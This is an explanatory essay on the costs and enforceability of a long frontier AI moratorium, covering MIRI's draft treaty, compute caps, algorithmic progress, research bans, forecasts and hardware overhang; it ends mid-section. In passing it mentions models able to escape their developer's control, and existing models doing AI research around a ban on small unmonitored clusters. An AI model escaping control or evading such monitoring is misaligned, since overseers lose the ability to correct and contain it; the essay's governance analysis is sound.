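# Costs and sustainability of a frontier AI moratorium begun decades before transformative AI

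## What a long AI moratorium would stop, and why the date of the danger matters

A moratorium on frontier AI is a binding halt, lasting years, to the training of AI systems above a set limit. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, currently build these systems. Proponents of a moratorium, or "freeze", mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and they want the work halted until somebody does. Some of their plans would last decades.

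The starting date of a long moratorium matters because a moratorium has costs every year it lasts, but it can prevent a catastrophe only in years when somebody could otherwise have built a dangerous system. Suppose governments begin one in 2027. If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived in 2030, the moratorium starts blocking it after three years. If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived in 2045, governments have to maintain the moratorium for eighteen years before it blocks anything dangerous.

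### Training, inference and the cap

Developers train a modern AI model by using specialised chips to repeatedly adjust the billions or trillions of numbers in a network, called weights, until it predicts text or completes tasks well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. A company trains a given model more or less once, then runs it many millions of times.

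Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Counts can be very large, such as 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). A training cap is the most training compute that a moratorium allows.

The main reason to cap compute rather than capability is that inspectors can check compute. Nobody can tell how dangerous a model is by looking at its weights, but frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few firms can make. Compute is an imperfect proxy for the capabilities people worry about, though, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute.

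### Three plans and a six-month letter

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The article-by-article version, MIRI's *Summary*, adds a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

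These limits are strict by today's standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the cap. According to MIRI, about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The first was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Under the treaty, no company could legally train GPT-4 again. Companies could keep running existing models, because the ban applies to new training and the drafters want to keep current applications available. They also exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

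To stop people from training in secret, the treaty would put every cluster of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" into a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 10^15 operations per second in theory and perhaps half that in practice. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of 16 could therefore pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but would need around four years to reach the outright ban at 10^24, at least with current chips.

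The treaty also restricts research, and these restrictions are probably its most contentious part. They cover work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many sites, and on methods that would sharply cut the compute a capable general model needs. Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that capability comes from both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. They think the people with the relevant skills, likely thousands or tens of thousands, are few enough to track.

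The halt would have no end date. The drafters intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, "potentially decades." Signatories would hold a review conference every three years, and any of them could leave on 12 months' notice.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, first calls on countries to immediately adopt measures that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would use that time to build international institutions that could oversee the technology afterwards.

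The newest plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), works quite differently. It is a scenario by six authors at the nonprofit, which is best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that ended badly for humanity. In the new scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries track down nearly all the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can audit. They then set a ceiling on capability and raise it together in steps from the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they hold it at roughly the level of the best human experts and use systems at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development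 would stretch over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

For most of its length, then, Plan A only limits the pace of AI development. It becomes something like a moratorium only during the hold in the mid-2030s. Plan A also describes a stricter alternative, "Plan S", which shuts down frontier development. One version of Plan S, raised in the discussion under the essay, aims to gain more than 25 years. In a reply there, someone on the AI Futures Project side calls Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

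The idea of an AI pause first became famous in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols. None of the labs stopped. Even if they had, a six-month pause would have raised almost none of the problems that a 20-year one does, because chips don't improve much in six months and governments don't usually change hands several times.

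### Why MIRI wants decades

The argument for such a long halt rests mainly on uncertainty about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Scher and colleagues think the problem is probably hard, and that people will struggle to know whether they have solved it, because a model's behaviour emerges from automated training and nobody can trace why it made a particular choice. When MIRI announced the treaty, it said the halt "could mean decades" because the field is immature and large neural networks are opaque.

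They are unsure whether the pause needs to last decades. They say five years might cut the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might also fall short. Since nobody knows which, they would build an agreement that could last a long time and let world leaders shorten it later. This makes some sense, because ending a treaty early is much easier than extending one that is about to expire.

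The argument also rests on problems other than alignment. Even if somebody solved alignment quickly, governments would still face mass unemployment, misuse by criminals or hostile states, and the prospect of a handful of people controlling the most powerful technology ever built. It is also uncertain how hard these problems are, and the drafters expect leaders to want years, at the least, to address them.

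A brief pause might be enough if AI could do the alignment research. Some AI companies have worked towards this, and Plan A depends on it. The MIRI team considers it a gamble. The first systems able to do the work might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might not be safe to rely on.

Most of this is an argument about how long the work will take. It supports a halt only if superintelligence will arrive before the work is done. The drafters think it will. They say developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and they cite forecasts that AI research will be automated between 2028 and 2033. If the danger were twenty years off, alignment researchers would have twenty years even without a halt. A halt might still help them, but someone would have to show how.

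### Two ways to end up in the 2040s

It is easy to confuse two quite different situations here, partly because of the title *AI 2040*.

In that scenario the danger is close. The AI Futures Project says in its announcement that superintelligence would have come in 2030 without the deal. The deal delays it to 2040, a date the project recommends rather than forecasts, so the world should not expect to have until 2040 to prepare if it does nothing.

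An *early moratorium* is one that governments begin in the 2020s when, without it, transformative AI would not have arrived until the 2040s. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The early moratorium is the focus here because it is the case in which a long freeze accumulates costs with the least benefit.

How much a freeze holds back depends heavily on when the danger would otherwise have arrived. A freeze from 2027 to 2047 would hold back a danger due in 2030 for 17 of its 20 years, but one due in 2045 for only two. A ten-year freeze starting in 2027 would end in 2037, eight years before a danger due in 2045. It might still delay that danger, because some of the work that companies would have done during the freeze would remain undone. The length of the delay would depend on what builds up in the meantime.

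The date of the danger also matters politically. A version of the MIRI treaty that took effect in 2027 would go through six review conferences by 2045. In the early case, delegates at the first five would be renewing a ban on something that nobody could have built yet, even without the ban. They wouldn't know this, because during a freeze, a danger that the freeze is holding back looks much the same as one that was never close.

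Alexander also considers a third possibility, in which AI stays modest. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that if the world is only on track for "a few cool gee-whiz AI innovations in the 2040s", then he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. This differs from the early-moratorium case, in which AI does become transformative and dangerous, but much later than he expects.

### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

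The 2040s date is an assumption, and most of the recent evidence is against it. *AI 2040* predicts that companies will build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, so by 2036 at the latest.

The AI Futures Project's more detailed forecasts have moved earlier over the year. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the project and expects faster progress than its other forecasters. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

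A bigger jump followed in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose its automated researchers over a team of the best human ones working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so they are the right kind to compare with the supposition.

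The main reason for the jump was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic, a leading developer, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, using the most aggressive version of their model, they had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

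This is a single estimate about one company, and METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters wrote their post quickly, warn that it may contain errors, and haven't settled why their model's prediction was wrong. They also campaign for a slowdown, so the conclusion suits them. But they also tried several simpler methods that don't all rely on the same data, and most of these gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. For a date in the 2040s to be right, all of these methods would have to be off by well over a decade.

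A separate METR report, from 20 November 2026, covers AI models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's mostly software tasks, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

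The record of past forecasts doesn't support a date in the 2040s either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. An 18-month test can't settle a question about the 2040s, but it is a reason not to trust a late date merely because sober people believe it.

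Some sober people think transformative AI is decades away. Ege Erdil, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, argued for a wait of several decades. In the same year Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the economy over decades, because institutions adopt new technology slowly whatever it can do. Both arguments came before the acceleration of 2026, but people still hold the position. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection when Plan A came out in July was that superintelligence is nowhere near and that there is no reason to slow something already slow enough. One objector brought up radiologists, because people have been predicting for years that AI will replace them.

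### What would have to slow down

The time horizon would have to double a little over six times to grow from 27 hours to a working year, about 2,000 hours. At the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling, it would get there in the autumn of 2028. For it to get there in 2042 instead, each doubling would have to take about 29 months, eight times as long as at the current pace.

The AI Futures Project used a different measure in August, and it gives a similar answer. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift stood at 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

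log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

That gives a date of spring 2028. To delay it until 2042, the doubling time would have to increase from five months to more than three and a half years.

Neither sum should carry much weight on its own. Trends can change, and the forecasters themselves say it's unclear what time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. An automated coder also isn't transformative AI. But by these sums, both milestones would still arrive in the early 2030s if progress slowed to half its current speed, so a mild slowdown wouldn't put them decades away.

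An eightfold slowdown could happen if growth in training compute stalled, either because investors lost patience or because the chip supply was disrupted. Most AI chips pass through one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. A war or blockade could interrupt that supply for years, but to slow progress eightfold the interruption would have to last a great many years, with nobody managing to rebuild elsewhere. Research could also run into a bottleneck that more AI labour doesn't relieve, such as a shortage of good training data or experiments that take a fixed amount of time. The August forecasts left some room for such delays. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gave an 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035, leaving 20% for later or never. A path with a late automated coder and then a slow decade would end in the 2040s. After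 November's revision that path looks considerably less likely, though nobody has ruled it out.

Transformative AI could also arrive in the 2040s the way Narayanan and Kapoor describe, with models that keep improving and an economy that takes decades to absorb them. This is perhaps the easier scenario to believe, but it doesn't really make a moratorium early. A training cap limits what models can do, and a model that can design a pathogen or escape its developer's control is dangerous as soon as it is trained, however long hospitals and insurance companies take to adopt it. If these capabilities arrive around 2030 and only the economic change waits until the 2040s, a freeze that begins in 2027 is only about three years early. It would be decades early only if the capabilities themselves came late, which is the scenario current evidence supports least.

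## How a fixed limit on training weakens as algorithms improve

If the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty stayed fixed, the best model anyone could legally train would still improve every year, as researchers designed better networks, adjusted the training procedure and prepared better data.

People in the field describe this with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

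Efficiency is defined as 1 in a chosen base year. If developers can match a base-year model with a third of the compute one year later, efficiency has risen to 3, and a run of 10^24 FLOP now achieves what would have taken 3 × 10^24 the year before. A cap limits the compute used in a run but not its efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on a broad exam-style test.

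### How fast algorithms have improved

The usual figure is a threefold gain each year, and MIRI uses it too. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each one predicted passages of ordinary text. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow:

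L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues added time by assuming that each year of progress makes a model perform as if its weights and training text had each grown by a fixed percentage, and they fitted those percentages to the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so multiplying the two gains gives the gain in compute. They found that the compute needed for a given error halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of a little under threefold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5-fold.

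The method wrongly assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong, and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the criticism potentially devastating.

Still, quite different methods give similar estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running open models at a fixed benchmark score and, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, puts algorithmic gains at about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) works backwards from METR's time horizons and gets 3.5-fold a year, including some gains from post-training.

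Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares individual models and gets estimates from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of around tenfold, though it describes this method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by tracking the least training compute yet used to reach each level of capability. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold, but he says his answer might change from day to day.

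The highest figures partly measure how little compute a latecomer needs to match an existing model. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability for 3% of the compute. During a freeze, developers could distil the models that existed when it began, so capped models might quickly catch up with the old frontier, though distillation wouldn't take them past it. Catching up is fairly harmless in an early moratorium, since by assumption nothing at the old frontier is dangerous.

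### Gains that depend on scale

These rates all come from a period when training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year, and some of the progress may depend on that growth.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the historical gains by identifying the improvements behind them. They trained small models with and without modern improvements, and found that together these cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Other innovations, taken from the literature, added less than another factor of ten. The total is therefore less than 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period, 2012 to 2023.

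To find the rest, they trained two kinds of network at a range of sizes: the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of it came from the transformer and from a better rule for balancing model size against training data, both of which help more at larger scales.

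If this is right, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from building bigger models. A transformer's lead over an LSTM widens as companies use more compute, even without new ideas. Under a cap, models stop growing, so this part of the progress stops too.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so extending their results to frontier models requires a very long extrapolation. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data, which Ho thinks may account for much of recent progress. He points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

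### Shrinking the cap

To hold capability where it was on the first day of a freeze, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency rose. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the cap after t years would have to be 10^24 / g^t. The limit on unmonitored clusters, which starts at 16 H100s, would have to shrink at the same rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after 10 years (FLOP) | Cap after 20 years (FLOP) | Time until the 16-chip limit falls to one chip |
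|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 7 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^21 | 10.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.7 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^14 | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 10^14 | 10^4 | 1.2 years |

The treaty's drafters assume that an H100 using low-precision arithmetic can do about 10^15 operations per second in practice. At that speed, and with threefold progress, a single H100 would need just under five hours to do all the training allowed after ten years, and less than a second to do all the training allowed after twenty.

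The twenty-year figure of 3 × 10^14 FLOP is absurd. It would be enough to train a model with a billion weights on about 48,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly a novella, and that model would have to be as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today. The tenfold row reaches that figure in half the time and ends with a training run of ten thousand operations. So the trend has to flatten somewhere, though nobody knows where. One reason to expect this is that the scaling experiments found smaller gains in small training runs, so each cut to the cap would also remove some of the algorithmic gains that made the cut necessary. On the other hand, Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist.

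The 1.3-fold row is a deliberately slow case, close to the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' work implies for tiny training runs of 10^16 FLOP, where the total gain from 2012 to 2023 may have been only 20-fold. Even at this rate, efficiency rises 190-fold over twenty years. To compensate, the cap would have to fall to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the treaty's monitoring threshold. At the chip speed the drafters assume, someone with 16 H100s could do that much training in under four days.

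The cluster limit becomes a problem sooner than the cap does. Scher and colleagues say inspectors can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips but may have difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find. If algorithms improve threefold a year, inspectors would need to look for single chips before the first of the review conferences held every three years. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible.

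In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can lower the limits immediately, but keeping them lower for more than thirty days requires the approval of both the United States and China. Over twenty years, the two governments would have to agree to tighten the rules repeatedly, each time based on an estimate that experts can't narrow to within a factor of ten.

### How much slack an early moratorium has

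However, governments may only need to keep capability below the dangerous level rather than hold it constant, and in an early moratorium that level is far above existing capability.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes growth in effective compute to cheaper hardware (1.5-fold a year), more spending (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (3-fold), which multiply to about 11-fold a year. A fixed cap on training compute removes the first two. Algorithms account for about 45% of the growth, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. If dangerous AI were 18 years away without a cap, a fixed cap would extend the wait to about 40 years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, but only to about 19 years if they improved tenfold a year.

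This rough calculation assumes that danger depends only on effective compute, and that compute would otherwise have kept growing. If AI is late because compute growth stalls on its own, a cap prevents less growth and delays AI by less. Still, the calculation suggests that if a moratorium starts decades early, governments could leave the cap unchanged for many years without much risk. But they wouldn't know they were that early, and a government that thinks danger may be close has to tighten the limits from the start.

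### Research with less compute and fewer people

Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under a freeze, because researchers would lose some of what they need, including compute for experiments. But they may not need much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, back to the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible on eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight older chips. That is 1/250 of the amount at which the treaty would require monitoring.

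Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute could slow it substantially. They disagree partly because they count different things. Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and the later, larger tests that show whether an idea still works at scale, which many ideas fail. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described innovations that look good in small models and disappoint in large ones. Other ideas may work well only in large models, so researchers confined to small experiments might discard an idea as good as the transformer.

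This matters less under a cap, because an idea only has to work at the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP to make capped models better. Barnett's data suggest that caps will hinder algorithmic research more in future than they would have in the past, because the compute behind a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median experiment will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

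Research also needs people, and past progress came from a fast-growing workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites headcount growth at AI labs of roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT. A freeze would end that growth and probably reverse it, since a company that can't train a larger model has less reason to pay people to design one. The company would still want to cut the cost of running its existing models, and some of that work would carry over to training.

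Nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve when an industry shuts down. With less compute and fewer people, the rate would probably fall well below threefold a year, but it seems unlikely to reach zero unless governments also stopped research on algorithms.

### Banning the research

Under MIRI's treaty, an international office would sort sensitive research into work it only monitors and work it bans. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish banned work, and they would have to punish people who carried it out. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

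The draft includes several checks for banned research. The United States and China would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code first. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence of banned research. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum.

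The number of people inspectors would have to watch depends on whom they count as an AI researcher. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have basic training in the subject. Interviews might work well for the company staff. But over twenty years, a new generation of researchers would emerge who had never worked at an AI company and whom inspectors had not identified.

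Surprise inspections have a more obvious weakness, which is that inspecting a suspected site needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, at first the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection in its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to make up for this, but while those agencies are probably good at noticing large projects, they are less likely to notice a few people working with ordinary computers.

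Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers this one of the biggest uncertainties about any long pause. He thinks a government that seriously tried could enforce a research ban at home fairly well, but would find it harder to verify that a rival was doing the same. The United States might be able to confirm that China isn't building new data centres, but it would have far more trouble ruling out a secret programme to improve algorithms on unmonitored chips. He says surveillance thorough enough to rule that out would itself be frightening.

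Carlsmith also calculates that if algorithms keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, a rule-breaker with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause, so these times are probably too short, but he still calls the difficulty of policing algorithms a "potentially fatal" barrier to pauses lasting decades. He thinks a pause of a few years, and possibly a fair bit longer, could work, especially if the limits on compute tightened as algorithms improved.

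MIRI's own staff acknowledge that the ban could be hard to enforce. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists failed research restrictions among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments that won't let inspectors into military data centres may not let them into classified research programmes either, and this undermines trust even if no such programmes exist. Barnett still thinks that any halt longer than a few months needs some restriction on research.

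### Sudden advances and other kinds of AI

Progress has sometimes come in jumps, which would give governments less warning than a steady decline in the compute needed. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. To offset an advance of that size during a freeze, the treaty's officials would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 chips to about two. They could change the number quickly, but inspectors would then have to find all the clusters that had just become illegal.

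Jumps like this are rare enough that planners could reasonably ignore them for a six-month pause, but not for a twenty-year freeze. The transformer appeared in 2017, and developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in 2024. Epoch AI reports that the early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some benchmarks. Two advances of that size would substantially weaken any fixed limit, even if nothing else improved.

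Researchers might also make progress with something other than deep learning, the method behind today's models. Scher and colleagues mention approaches modelled on the brain, evolutionary algorithms and older symbolic methods. They think these would probably need far less compute, and accept that the agreement would not be robust if such approaches succeeded. It therefore lets officials extend the research ban to other approaches that seem likely to lead to superintelligence. None of them looks close to doing so now. But a long freeze would give ambitious researchers a reason to work on whatever the rules didn't yet cover, and if it began early, they would have decades to do it.

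### When existing models do the research

The analysis so far assumes that people do the research. But AI companies are racing to automate it, as Barnett points out, and METR guesses that AI already accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Automated research affects a part of MIRI's treaty that had seemed fairly safe, the permission to keep running existing models.

When Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty in 2025, they justified letting people run existing models partly by saying that those models didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI research much. They also warned that inspectors would find it much harder to check what a model is being used for than whether someone is training a new one. If the models that exist when a freeze begins can do AI research, anyone with the right chips can use them to get around the research ban, and interviewing a few thousand scientists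 will do little to prevent it.

Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a handful. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, have just enough memory to hold that, so they could run such a model. Nobody has a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, so deleting the models wouldn't solve the problem. Barnett thinks governments would also have to monitor inference, including on small clusters, and that this might be prohibitively difficult.

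It is less clear how much the models could achieve. They would face the same shortage of compute for experiments as human researchers, and if the big gains only appear at scale, a cap would hold them back too. Ho thinks this bottleneck makes a runaway acceleration less likely, but he still thinks there is about a 15% chance that AI would improve software efficiency 100,000-fold within a year of automating research. That estimate is for a world without a freeze, where the models could use all the compute their companies own.

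An early moratorium gives a further reason to doubt that the models would achieve much. If dangerous AI would not otherwise arrive until the 2040s, companies would have spent nearly two decades using AI researchers, with full-scale experiments, and still not have built it. The same models confined to small clusters would be unlikely to build it much sooner. They seriously threaten a freeze mainly if dangerous AI is close.

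A moratorium that begins in 2027 probably has to monitor inference from the first day, even if the danger turns out to be twenty years away. One that began in 2024, before models could do much research, could have left inference largely unmonitored.

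## How chips accumulate during a freeze, and what happens when it is lifted

A cap on training doesn't by itself stop companies from buying chips or designers from improving them. After a twenty-year freeze, a developer might be able to afford a far larger training run than anyone could at the start. People in the field use the term "hardware overhang" for computing power that developers are barred from using for large training runs during a freeze but can use for them once it ends. Better algorithms can accumulate in the same way.

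Once the freeze is lifted, two decades of held-back progress could arrive within a year or two. That would give safety researchers little time to study each new generation of models and everyone else little time to get used to it.

### What happens to the stock of chips

The world's stock of AI chips changes each year by what factories add and what owners scrap:

stock next year = stock this year + production − retirements

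New production is currently by far the largest influence on the stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Roughly 16 million of those were running, if a chip takes three months to install. The stock tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI puts its average growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. The capacity of newly sold chips grows more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped more capacity than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

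People disagree about how long the chips last. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives them a useful life of one to three years. The newsletter *On GPU Depreciation* notes that Microsoft's cloud service kept some older Nvidia chips for seven to nine years. Epoch AI measured only the time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it, and found a median of 3.9 years for modern designs. A chip too old for frontier training can still run trained models for years.

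Owners mostly scrap chips because better ones come along. In a data centre with a limited power supply, a new chip can earn several times as much from the same electricity, and Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that the old chip isn't worth running once the gap is large enough. If a freeze stopped designers from improving chips, owners could keep them in use longer, since they would have little reason to replace a chip until it broke.

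For a twenty-year freeze, though, the disagreement over chip lifetimes hardly matters. Suppose that from 2027 the world spends the same amount on chips every year, and that each dollar buys 35% more performance than the year before. Tripling a chip's life from three years to nine would make the stock in 2047 only about 60% larger, because the newest chips would provide most of the computing power. If factories stopped completely, the chips of 2027 would be gone well before 2047 whether they lasted three years or nine. An overhang can therefore build up over twenty years only if an industry keeps making and improving chips.

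The industry would probably keep going. MIRI's draft treaty allows companies to keep running existing models, and demand for that is growing quickly. Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing power for AI agents if current trends continued. Much of the stock of chips is also not used for frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as smaller language models, image generation, robotics and biology. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Outsiders estimated that in mid-2025 it used around half of its share to choose which posts and advertisements people saw, which a ban on training frontier models would not stop.

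On the other hand, companies are spending far more than those uses would justify because they are betting on better models. Yearly investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion and takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading it. If nobody could legally train better models, a lot of this money would presumably go elsewhere.

An overhang could build up even if spending on chips fell sharply. If spending dropped by 90% in 2027 and never recovered, and chips lasted six years, the stock in 2047 would still be nearly 80 times larger than in 2027, so long as performance per dollar kept rising by 35% a year. With no improvement in chips, the stock would shrink to about a third of its 2027 size. Improvements in chips therefore matter much more than spending. But those improvements depend on spending, since sales of each generation pay for the next, and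 an industry that had lost nine-tenths of its revenue would probably improve its chips more slowly.

Governments could also control production directly, and chips are probably the easiest part of AI to control. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on three companies that make most of the specialised memory, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Huawei's separate supply chain accounted for about 6% of chips in 2025, so controls would need China's agreement. Despite export controls, perhaps 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. But those chips were made legally, and a limit on production would leave much less to smuggle.

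Controls that only made chips more expensive would wear off. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI (not the MIRI researcher Barnett who traced the 36 innovations), made this point in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban raised the price elevenfold, about a decade of ordinary progress would bring it back down. To prevent an overhang, governments would have to stop chips from improving. MIRI's treaty is meant to do this by restricting research on more efficient chips.

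### The size of the jump

Suppose governments leave chip design alone and chip efficiency improves by 35% a year. The AI Futures Project uses the same rate in *Compute Forecast*, an appendix to its first scenario, AI 2027. This is low compared with recent growth. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, it has risen by 32% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years.

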